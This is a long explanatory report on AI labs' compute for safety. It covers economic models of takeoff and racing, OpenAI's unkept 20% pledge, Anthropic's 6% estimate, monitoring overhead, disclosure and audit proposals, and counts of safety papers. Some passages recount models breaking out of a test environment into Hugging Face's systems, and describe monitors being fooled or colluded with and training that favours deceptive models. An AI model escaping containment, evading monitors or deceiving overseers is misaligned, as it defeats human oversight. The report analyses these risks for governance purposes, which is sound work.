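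At the reference split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Moving five percentage points from capability research to safety doubles the safety share to 10%. It also cuts capability research compute by a tenth, and since √0.9 ≈ 0.95, the pace of progress at any given date and level of capability drops by about 5%. The takeoff period lengthens by only about 0.6 months, because the lab's compute keeps growing during that time.

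Doubling the safety share speeds up safety learning by only about 21%. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the lab learns from models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If the five percentage points came from compute used to serve customers, safety learning would speed up just as much and capability would arrive on schedule, but customers would lose about 6% of the value of their service during the takeoff period.

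### Who should give up the compute

Gan asks which source a regulator should use to minimize the chance of catastrophe, defined as permanently losing control of AI. The regulator can't reduce service to customers by more than a set amount or delay any level of capability by more than 12 months.

When a lab moves compute from capability research to safety, its safety researchers get more time before each new level of capability arrives, but the lab also spends longer at each level with models that are already dangerous. In the main scenario the extra research time matters more, so moving a percentage point of compute to safety from capability research reduces the danger 25% more than moving it from serving customers.

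It also costs customers something, since better models reach them later. They wait longer, too, for the end of the takeoff period, when the lab no longer needs its capability-research chips and can use them for customers. How much this delay hurts depends on how many of the chips customers could use:

- If customers could use all the freed compute, their share would jump to 95%. Delay is expensive, so customers should pay for the extra safety work.
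- If they could use no more than their original 45%, they lose little by waiting, and capability research should pay too.

The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% after the takeoff period, but this figure isn't very robust. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, or if ε is below 0.31, cutting research causes so little delay that the compute should come from research, however much customers can use. If research starts with less than 42%, or if ε is above 0.85, the compute should come from customers in both cases. The company accounts that Gan cites include research shares both above and below 64%.

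The answer also depends on the size of the sacrifice. Customers value their first units of service most, so each further cut hurts them more. Once the regulator may take about 30% of the service that customers would have received during the takeoff period, capability research becomes the better source, even if customers could use every freed chip. Gan chose how steeply the value of extra service falls, and a different choice can reverse the recommendation.

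### Where the fall from 75% to 51% comes from

In Gan's main result, extra safety compute cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. All of that compute is taken from customers, who lose 11.5% of their service during the takeoff period. A constant safety share of nearly 15% would lower the probability only to 58%. The plan that reaches 51% starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and tapers to the usual 5% by the halfway point on the capability scale. Starting high works better because what the lab learns early protects it against all later dangers, and because customers lose less while models are weaker and chips fewer. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well would lower the probability by less than one more percentage point.

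The 75% figure, for a lab going at full speed, is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats it as the upper end of a range and also tries 25%, from which the same plan lowers the probability to 14%. In both cases the plan removes about half of the cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks at each moment of the takeoff period.

That halving depends on another judgment from the same example, that strict safety rules would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan interprets this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match. If the pause lowered the probability only to 50%, the probability under the plan would be 58% instead of 51%. If the pause lowered it to 30%, the plan's figure would be 43%. In a harsher test, safety research is only a quarter as productive and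 everything else about the danger stays the same. Full speed then leads to catastrophe 98% of the time, and a constant safety share of nearly 15% lowers this by about one percentage point.

The model shows what follows if safety research is very productive, but provides no evidence that it is. It also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, and that a regulator can tell safety research from capability research and enforce the split between them. The single lab in the model has no aims of its own and no rivals that react to it.

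### Adding the rivals back

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several competing labs in the same scenario. Safety stays at 5% of compute, and each lab chooses how much of the rest to use for capability research. Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. The results change sharply with the number of labs and whether one rule binds them all.

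| Labs | Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The gap arises because racing labs require a much larger reduction in hazard before they accept delay. Under a common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset the cost of receiving the money later. When three labs race, each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which triples the threshold to 0.75 points. The fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5 points, so each lab refuses a month's delay unless it lowers the hazard by more than 8 points.

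Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would put exactly 50% into capability research. The model therefore can't show that competition is why real labs spend what they do. It does show that if labs do go that fast in such a dangerous world, impatience and disregard for others' losses are too weak to explain it on their own. The effect of adding labs also depends on the assumption that, at any given research share, the industry's total danger stays the same however many labs there are. If each new lab brings its own danger, the labs may race less hard, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

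In the model, requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. Coordinated labs could reach 4% with the same safety share, but racing labs put the entire remaining 75% into capability research. They can spend no compute on serving customers because income from customers doesn't count in their payoff. A real company that did this would soon run out of money, which suggests that the model exaggerates how much labs would offset such a rule.

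In all of these models, a lab needs no permission to slow down, as Sacks points out, but the models also differ on how much good one careful lab can do by slowing. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down too when a lab credibly promises to do so. In Gan's race, if one lab makes a small cut, its rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps anyway. Otherwise they speed up. If the cut is big, they slow part of the way, but the industry still gets much less safety than it would from a common rule.

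In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the coordinated pace because none could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that in practice labs release findings late and would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would also read what was published.

All these models treat a company as a single decision-maker with one goal, leaving out boards, worried employees and investors who want their money back. They also can't be used to infer a lab's motives from its budget. A lab that spends 5% of its compute on safety may be racing, may believe that safety needs little compute, or may have run out of useful safety experiments. To test the predictions about compute, Gan would need to know how much compute goes to research, how much customers use, how many chips sit idle, how fast capability is advancing, and the rate at which particular safety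 work reduces danger. A company's own records could supply the compute figures, but not how much danger each chip-hour of safety research removed.

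## How much computing power goes to safety

Comparing these models with real companies requires data on how the companies use their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have each released some figures, and a few more come from journalists and a stock-market filing. Nearly all are percentages, but of different totals, so a "20% safety share" could mean a fifth of all the chips a company runs, a fifth of those it uses for research, or a fifth of what it had on one day in 2023.

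### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after forming it.

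OpenAI never kept the promise, according to half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work who were interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute in between. The sources said that the team's budget never came close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

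All the sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. They agreed that the team got far less than 20%, but disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then had to reinstate him. Sutskever had voted for the firing, and in him the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start. The five sources' account implies that the pledge depended heavily on Sutskever's standing in the company, while the other source's account suggests that OpenAI may never have budgeted for it.

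According to one source, the team didn't have enough chips for its more ambitious ideas, though it did publish experiments in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. After Leike complained in public, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They also favored testing the models under development over theoretical work on future ones, but that preference doesn't explain why the team was short of chips.

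Kahn's sources gave no exact figure for what the team received. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported one, of 1 to 2%.

### What the 20% could have meant

OpenAI never told the team how to calculate its 20%. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

An example shows how much this matters. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its capacity then doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800 units. Over four years it would have 1,500 units.

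| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 compute, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 20% of the 2023 compute, spread evenly over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 1.3% |

The words "to date" tie OpenAI's pledge to the compute it had in July 2023, so safety's share would shrink as the company grew. The top row shows what most people would probably understand by "20% of our compute", which is not what OpenAI wrote. Even on the more generous of the other two readings, 20 units every year, the share would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. If capacity tripled every year instead of doubling, safety's share would be smaller still, and 20 units a year would come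 to 2% of the four-year total of 4,000 units.

The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. That would make the pledge larger than a fifth of the chips it was running at the time.

The New Yorker's figure is low on almost any reading. If it means 1 to 2% of all OpenAI's compute while the team existed, the team got one or two units in the example, when an even spread would have given it five. Only the schedule that leaves most of the compute to the last year is consistent with the figure, and OpenAI disbanded the team more than two years before that year was due to begin. It moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs in the company. They may have continued some of their research in those jobs, but it would have been much harder to tell how much compute that research received.

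OpenAI could have met the literal terms of its pledge with a small fraction of the computing power people would expect from the headline number, and according to Kahn, it didn't give the team even that much. A pledge of a specific number of chip-hours per quarter would have been much easier to check.

### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

On September 17, 2026, days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It proposed measuring how much AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab allocates its compute, and it gave its own numbers for all three. Anthropic argued that compute is one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify and so could be "a critical lever in a future pacing effort" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic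 details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D from July 13 to July 20, 2026 went to safety research, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* ("Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work", 2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The R&D total excludes compute used to serve customers, so safety research took a smaller share of Anthropic's total compute.

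Anthropic considers the figure conservative. It counted work as safety research only if the work didn't also make models more capable. RLHF, the training method that made chatbots both safer and more useful, would presumably not count. If a lab uses 6% of its R&D compute for pure safety work and 10% for work that serves both aims, its safety share is 6% by Anthropic's rule and 16% by a rule that counts both. Anthropic also left out a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses.

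The company adds that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute is a poor measure of overall effort. This is partly reasonable, since a researcher who studies the internals of an existing model doesn't have to train a new one. But the Superalignment team, which also did safety research, wanted far more chips than it got. A low share can mean that the experiments need little compute or that the researchers are waiting for chips. Figures on how many requests for compute from safety teams a lab refuses would help show which is true, and Kahn's sources described this kind of evidence at OpenAI.

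An average over several months would also be more informative than a figure for one week, because the safety share can change even when safety research doesn't. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of computing power a week and capability research uses 94. If a large training run ends and capability research drops to 44 units, the safety share doubles from 6% to 12% with no additional safety experiments.

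For AI R&D that is itself based on AI, Anthropic put the safety share higher, at about 12%. If this work is part of the R&D total, it used at most roughly half of all R&D compute, because at half, its safety research alone would account for the entire 6% that went to safety. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining compute was about 4%. In either case, Anthropic's safety research seems to rely more heavily on AI agents than its capability research does.

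Anthropic estimated that by August 2026 Claude was leading about 26% of its AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. This better-known figure, which IT之家 used in its headline, is a share of tasks, not of compute, so it can't be combined with the 12%. A task that takes an engineer all day may need very little compute. To make the estimate, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages into categories, then used Claude to judge how far AI had automated each category.

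For now, the 6% figure is Anthropic's own count, based on its own definitions. The company calls the measurements a prototype and acknowledges that labs would need common methods and independent checks before anyone could compare their figures. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so they can verify its safety practices and monitor figures like these.

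### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20% figure, which is easy to confuse with the pledge. The month before, its models had broken out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring of models during training and testing. It put the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", according to the text quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter.

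The monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or small chunk of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, its staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

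OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, and for evaluations, if the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the stronger Astra, OpenAI requires it for all use with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't said how much of its total compute it monitors.

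Without that last figure, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the safety share from the overhead. Suppose a lab has 1,000 units of compute. If 100 units run models that it monitors, the overhead is 20 units, or 2% of the total. If 300 do, the overhead is 60 units, or 6%. A lab that monitored everything would have a safety share of about 17% rather than 20%, because monitoring would add 20 units to every 100, making it 20 of every 120.

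OpenAI also said that the figure varies a lot between kinds of training and evaluation, so 20% is an average or a rough guide. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon responded to the announcement with "superalignment achieved", presumably a joke about the earlier 20%.

Monitoring also differs from safety research, which can produce knowledge that makes every later model safer. A lab has to repeat monitoring each time it runs a model, so the computing power it uses for monitoring grows with the amount of risky activity. If OpenAI doubled its training runs with Astra, it would use about twice as much computing power to monitor them, but it would hardly be a safer company. If it stopped the runs, this part of its safety computing would fall to zero.

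Monitoring also doesn't fix a model's aims. The same OpenAI employee called it highly effective with today's models but warned that the software will sometimes go down, people tire of false alarms, and models might collude with the systems that watch them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked what happens when monitoring catches a model misbehaving during training. If OpenAI throws out that one attempt and continues, training might favor models better at fooling the monitor. An OpenAI researcher answered that the company was trying to be careful about this and hadn't settled the details.

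Anthropic monitors its agents too, but it published counts of actions and transcripts rather than the computing power used, so its figures can't be compared with OpenAI's 20%. IT之家 reports that one system checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. In August 2026 it blocked one in every 47,000 decisions, out of more than a billion. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 reach a human reviewer.

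### Did OpenAI move compute to safety?

Altman told the journalist Alex Heath in August 2026 that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and to the new monitoring. Heath's TIME article *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had moved resources towards safety while pausing some of its frontier training.

The monitoring claim is believable because OpenAI described the system in detail and gave a rough cost for it. For alignment research, Altman gave no amount and no figures from before and after the change, and "a lot" is weak evidence given what happened to the 2023 pledge. It is also unclear how long the shift was meant to last. Pausing a large training run raises safety's share of the compute in use even if no chips move to safety research, and the share falls again when the run resumes.

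### What company accounts add

Companies that want to sell shares to the public must describe their business to regulators and can face legal trouble if they mislead investors. This gives a stock-market filing some advantage over a blog post as a source. Anthropic had filed its prospectus (Form S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission by late October 2026, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

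The economist Li Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, model development, customers or its own internal use. Anthropic also says that demand has historically exceeded supply. If so, Anthropic decides how to split its compute, and every chip that goes to safety research is one that a customer or a capability researcher would have used. The pool may be less flexible than the phrase suggests, because Anthropic warns in the same filing that if its needs change, it could be left with leased or specialized equipment that doesn't suit them.

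Gan also writes that, according to "one frontier lab's 2026 accounts", at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The lab is probably Anthropic, though Gan doesn't name it in that passage. The figure is above the 64% threshold in Gan's model. When research's share of compute is higher than that, any extra compute for safety comes out of capability research, however much compute customers could use.

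But the 73% includes safety research as well as capability research, and may also include free users, the company's own use of its models and idle chips. It is also a share of spending rather than of chip-hours. If a company trains its models on the newest chips and serves customers on older, cheaper ones, training will take up a larger share of its spending than of its chip-hours.

If the lab is Anthropic, the entire 73% is R&D, and 6% of that goes to safety, then safety research takes about 4.4% of all compute (0.73 × 0.06). If R&D were only half of all compute, safety research would take 3%. This is only a rough range, because the two inputs cover different periods and measure different things, but it suggests that Anthropic's safety research takes a little less than the 5% of total compute that Gan assumes for a lab going at full speed.

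### Is a third a fair target?

According to Gan's summary, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that at least a third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far below that.

A lab that uses 6 units of compute for safety research and 94 for capability research could raise safety's share to a third by adding 41 units to safety, nearly seven times the original amount. Without more chips, it would have to move about 27 units from capability research to safety, which would cut the compute for capability research by 29%. In Gan's model, where the speed of research grows with the square root of its compute, this cut would slow capability progress by about 16% at any given date and level of capability.

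The two percentages can't be compared directly, because a budget also pays for salaries and the one-third target covers ethical use as well as safety. Suppose a lab spends 70% of its R&D budget on chips and 30% on staff. If safety gets 6% of the compute and 20% of the staff spending, it gets about 10% of the budget, still far below a third. To reach a third without giving safety more compute, the lab would have to spend 97% of its staff budget on it. Compute alone therefore understates safety's share of the budget, but a lab that spends mostly on chips could hardly meet the target without moving many of them to safety work.

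Bengio and colleagues' target of a third is a judgment about priorities, not an estimate of how many useful safety experiments are held up by a lack of chips. If safety research needs little compute, much of the extra compute might go to waste. The target makes more sense for a budget, which can also pay for people, than as a rule about chips.

### What counts as capability research

A lab could raise the share of computing power it reports for safety by changing its definition of safety work. Proposals to limit capability research make this problem more serious, because a lab under such a limit would have a strong reason to call that research something else.

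In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set three requirements for a definition. First, cutting compute for the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. Second, this should remain true when companies rename or rearrange their work to get around the definition. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

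The simplest acceptable definition counts everything an AI company does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower one, so that companies can spend the rest of their compute on safety and on serving the public. They argue that public access to the models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Their definition exempts "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", among other things, but they would drop one or both of these exemptions if they proved too hard to police.

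When in doubt, they prefer to count work as capability research, because for their purposes missing work that speeds up AI is worse than including some that doesn't. They don't worry about how to classify work that uses very little compute.

This is sensible for a speed limit but makes the results awkward as a measure of safety effort. Safety work that also helps capabilities is counted as capabilities work, and the remainder can include product features unrelated to safety. A lab could therefore increase its "non-capabilities" research a lot without doing more safety research. Measuring the safety share would require a separate line for it.

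### How disclosure would work

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposed that labs regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used. He argues that nearly every form of pacing short of switching off the chips needs such reports, including rules that don't mention compute. For example, a lab that had promised to delay using a new model internally could break that promise by running the model on unmonitored chips.

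A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) described how the reports could work in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The company would log every job that runs on its chips. For research jobs, it would record who owns the job, which chips it used and when, the code and data, and any AI agent that started it. For customers' use, it would record the account, the model and whether the company later trains on the results. Each monitoring job would have to identify the work it monitors.

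The company then converts its different chips to a common unit, because chip counts alone can be misleading. If a lab gives its safety team 100 old chips and its capability team 100 new ones that are each three times as powerful, the safety team has half of the chips but only a quarter of the compute.

AI systems and human reviewers next sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. Dean and Larsen count any job that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Anthropic used much the same rule for its 6% figure. Finally, the company estimates how much of its compute was idle and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.

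Dean and Larsen illustrate this with two invented reports, one from a lab at full speed and one from a lab that has moved compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Full speed | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capability R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic that the lab later trains on also counts as capability compute, which brings the capability total to 66% in the full-speed example and 20% in the pacing example. Non-capability work is 4 of the 68 points of R&D in the full-speed example, or about 6%, the same as Anthropic's estimate. In the pacing example it is 11 of 30, or 37%, slightly more than the third that Bengio and colleagues wanted. Most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers and only 7 points go to other research, so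 the safety share of R&D rises mainly because total R&D shrinks.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a post introducing the same plan, estimates that limiting capability work to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid self-improvement by AI) by about a year. Larsen and Dean call the estimate rough and think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the time to put a more lasting policy in place.

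### How a lab could cheat

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would work against a company determined to mislead. Simple ways round it include doing capability research on chips outside the reporting system and labelling a capability project as safety research. They worry that both could happen without an outright lie, as managers under pressure gradually adjust their work to fit the categories. They propose that companies state explicitly that they are doing neither. A few employees might also hide work from their own leaders.

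Logging which agent started each job makes it harder for a lab to begin with a small safety project and let its agents launch a large capability project. Without the rule about customer traffic, a lab might collect training data and report it as customer service. But some customers have agreements that prevent the lab from keeping their conversations, so auditors can't read them.

Gan similarly writes that outsiders can detect and count compute, and that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one. Safety research is much harder to tell from capability research, because the same experiment may serve both.

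Dean and Larsen therefore propose publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects from each period, picked at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. This would work well against large-scale relabeling. If 10% of the compute in that category actually went to capability projects, the chance of finding at least one of them in 30 independent picks would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only 2% did, the chance would be about 45%. Someone would still have to recognize from the description that it was a capability project.

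They also want false reports to carry consequences. Companies could first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires them to publish, and later move them to financial reports or another channel with real legal liability. Chief executives and boards would then have a reason to check the numbers themselves.

With further measures, Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even when a company is trying to deceive them. That would be accurate enough to confirm that a lab had cut capability work from 66% to 20% of its compute. But if the error is 6% of all compute, it is larger than the 4% that non-capability research gets in their full-speed example, so auditors couldn't reliably tell whether a lab had doubled its safety research or stopped it.

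## What the labs publish, and whether safety research also raises capability

Published papers are easier to check than compute figures because anyone can count and read them. Unlike a share of chip-hours, they also show which safety problems a lab works on. Their weakness is that each lab decides what to publish and has different reasons for publishing safety and capability research.

### Eighty papers from three labs

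For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected the technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server for papers about developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's site or its first author worked at one of the companies. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the best fit among eleven categories.

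| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgments, even of work that people struggle to assess | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | 9 |
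| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce models' tendency to acquire power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Get models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Find kinds of AI that are safer from the start, for example with mathematical proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Deliberately build models that deceive or misbehave, in order to study them | 1 |
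| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Stop a model from doing harm even if its aims are bad | 0 |

The top four categories have 69 of the 80 papers, and the bottom five have only five. The zeros are a little misleading. DeepMind had already published tests of how AI agents cooperate, but the search left those papers out, for instance because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords.

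Delaney and colleagues also considered three commercial reasons for a company to work on each category: to improve its reputation, comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Human feedback helps with all three. It makes chatbots less likely to insult users or give illegal advice and, above all, makes them more helpful. Companies also have reason to develop their own safety evaluations, partly because they can make the tests easy to pass.

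Companies have reasons to avoid building model organisms, which are AI systems deliberately given flaws such as deception. News that a company has built a deceptive AI on purpose could alarm the public and encourage new regulation. The research could also make the company easier to sue, because a court is more likely to find a company negligent if it knew how its product might be unsafe. Delaney and colleagues predicted that research on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would remain neglected unless governments, charities or universities paid for it.

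The incentives fit the counts fairly well, but this is weak evidence, because it is easy to find a commercial motive for research a company has already done. There are also exceptions. Anthropic pioneered model organisms despite the incentives against them, and it wrote most of the interpretability papers, which may reflect its history and values more than profit.

### Safety's share of the papers

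Delaney and colleagues didn't count capability papers, so their 80 papers don't show what share of research is about safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) does, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers were written at six American universities and five companies (the same three labs plus Meta and Microsoft). An OpenAI model helped sort them and classed 1,178 as work on safety and reliability. Such work made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', with credit for joint papers split in proportion to the number of authors from each institution.

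The companies devote a slightly larger share of their papers to safety than the universities do, but Strauss and colleagues are more worried about what the companies study. Most of the companies' safety work is about training and testing models before release. Only 4% of all their papers touched on high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of the universities'. The companies published about six papers on persuasion, flattery and similar problems, and none on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued over these. The keyword search for high-risk areas will have missed some papers, but the gap is large.

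The trend at each lab is less certain. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, all published by the end of 2025. A Google model classified each one by its title as about safety or not. The safety share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its output from around 2023.

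That conclusion is too strong for the data. OpenAI's 59 posts span ten years, so a handful of posts can change the trend. Anthropic's share would also fall if its product teams published more while its safety researchers published as much as before. The author considered this possibility, and it seems likely because Anthropic's coding product had become a big business.

Most safety papers now come from outside the labs. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. Safety's share grew from 0.3% to 8.3%, for a total of 2,328 safety papers. Google DeepMind staff co-wrote 107 of them and led 42 of those. OpenAI staff co-wrote 74 and Anthropic staff 51. Together, the three labs contributed to at most about a tenth of the safety papers.

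Other counts differ widely because they define safety differently. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses a very broad definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, only about 2% of all AI research, even though the annual number more than quadrupled. ETO's *AI safety*, which has data up to 2024, lists the engineering company Bosch among the ten companies with the most safety articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

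### How the topics changed

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) tracks how the subject matter of safety research has changed, using AI models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%, and overtook AI ethics. Because the study covers the whole field, it is better evidence of the research going on around the labs than of what the labs themselves chose to do.

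In 2020, 56% of safety papers were about understanding how models work. By 2025 this had fallen to 33%. The share of papers on attacking models, constraining them or testing them for threats rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of ideas such as agency and goals, dropped from 18% to under 1%. Silva and Oduro link the change to the spread of chatbots, which researchers could attack and companies wanted to protect.

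The early percentages are unreliable because there were only 34 papers in 2020, and a falling share doesn't mean that researchers abandoned a topic. The number of papers on understanding models grew from 19 to more than 400. Agent foundations barely grew, from six papers to about eight, while the other topics expanded.

Very few safety papers dealt with the catastrophes that labs and safety advocates warn about. Across all six years, 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or controlling untrusted AI. Labs publish much of this work in reports and blog posts, which the conferences exclude, so the true number is higher.

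Silva and Oduro were mainly interested in whose safety the field studies. They argue that the field treats harm to Black people as outside its subject. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts named a Black community, and only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups. This result follows partly from their definition, which assigns most work on bias to ethics. But they also looked at the wording of 254 papers focused on race, regardless of how these were classified, and only three described racial harm as a safety problem.

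Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of another team that had classified many of the same papers. Of 1,882 papers that the other team classed as safety research, Silva and Oduro gave only 27% that label. They counted most of the rest as reliability research or general machine learning. A lab's measured share of safety research could therefore be several times larger under one definition than under another.

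### Why paper counts are a weak guide

A lab can raise the safety share of its published research without doing any new safety work, by keeping capability research secret. Suppose a lab produces 20 safety papers and 80 capability papers a year and publishes them all, for a safety share of 20%. If it starts withholding 60 of the capability papers to protect its lead, the share rises to 50%. Something like this may be happening. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding research from competitors. Anthropic had already said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish capability research.

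Labs hold back safety research too. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on defending a model can teach attackers how to get past the defense, so robustness is probably less neglected than published work suggests. Labs also have a reason to keep a method from rivals if it makes models both safer and more capable. Sometimes researchers don't want to spend weeks writing a paper. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also cites accounts from safety researchers at Google DeepMind who seemed to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish.

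Some safety work produces hardly any papers. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, although the labs run filters on their products all the time. Anthropic's safety classifiers and OpenAI's monitoring of its agents use a lot of compute, but neither would add much to a count of papers.

On the other hand, a lab may publish safety research partly for the reputational benefits that Ellen described. Outsiders can use a good paper whatever the motive behind it, but a long list of papers is weak evidence of how a lab behaves out of public view.

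### Testing whether safety benchmarks measure capability

All of these counts assume that someone can tell safety research from capability research, which is also the main difficulty in auditing compute. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for a way to do it with data instead of argument. They studied benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, in three steps:

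1. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and calculated the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of all the variation, so this one number works as a general capability score.
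3. They gave the same models a safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer, and calculated how closely the ranking matched the ranking by capability.

For the last step they used Spearman's rank correlation:

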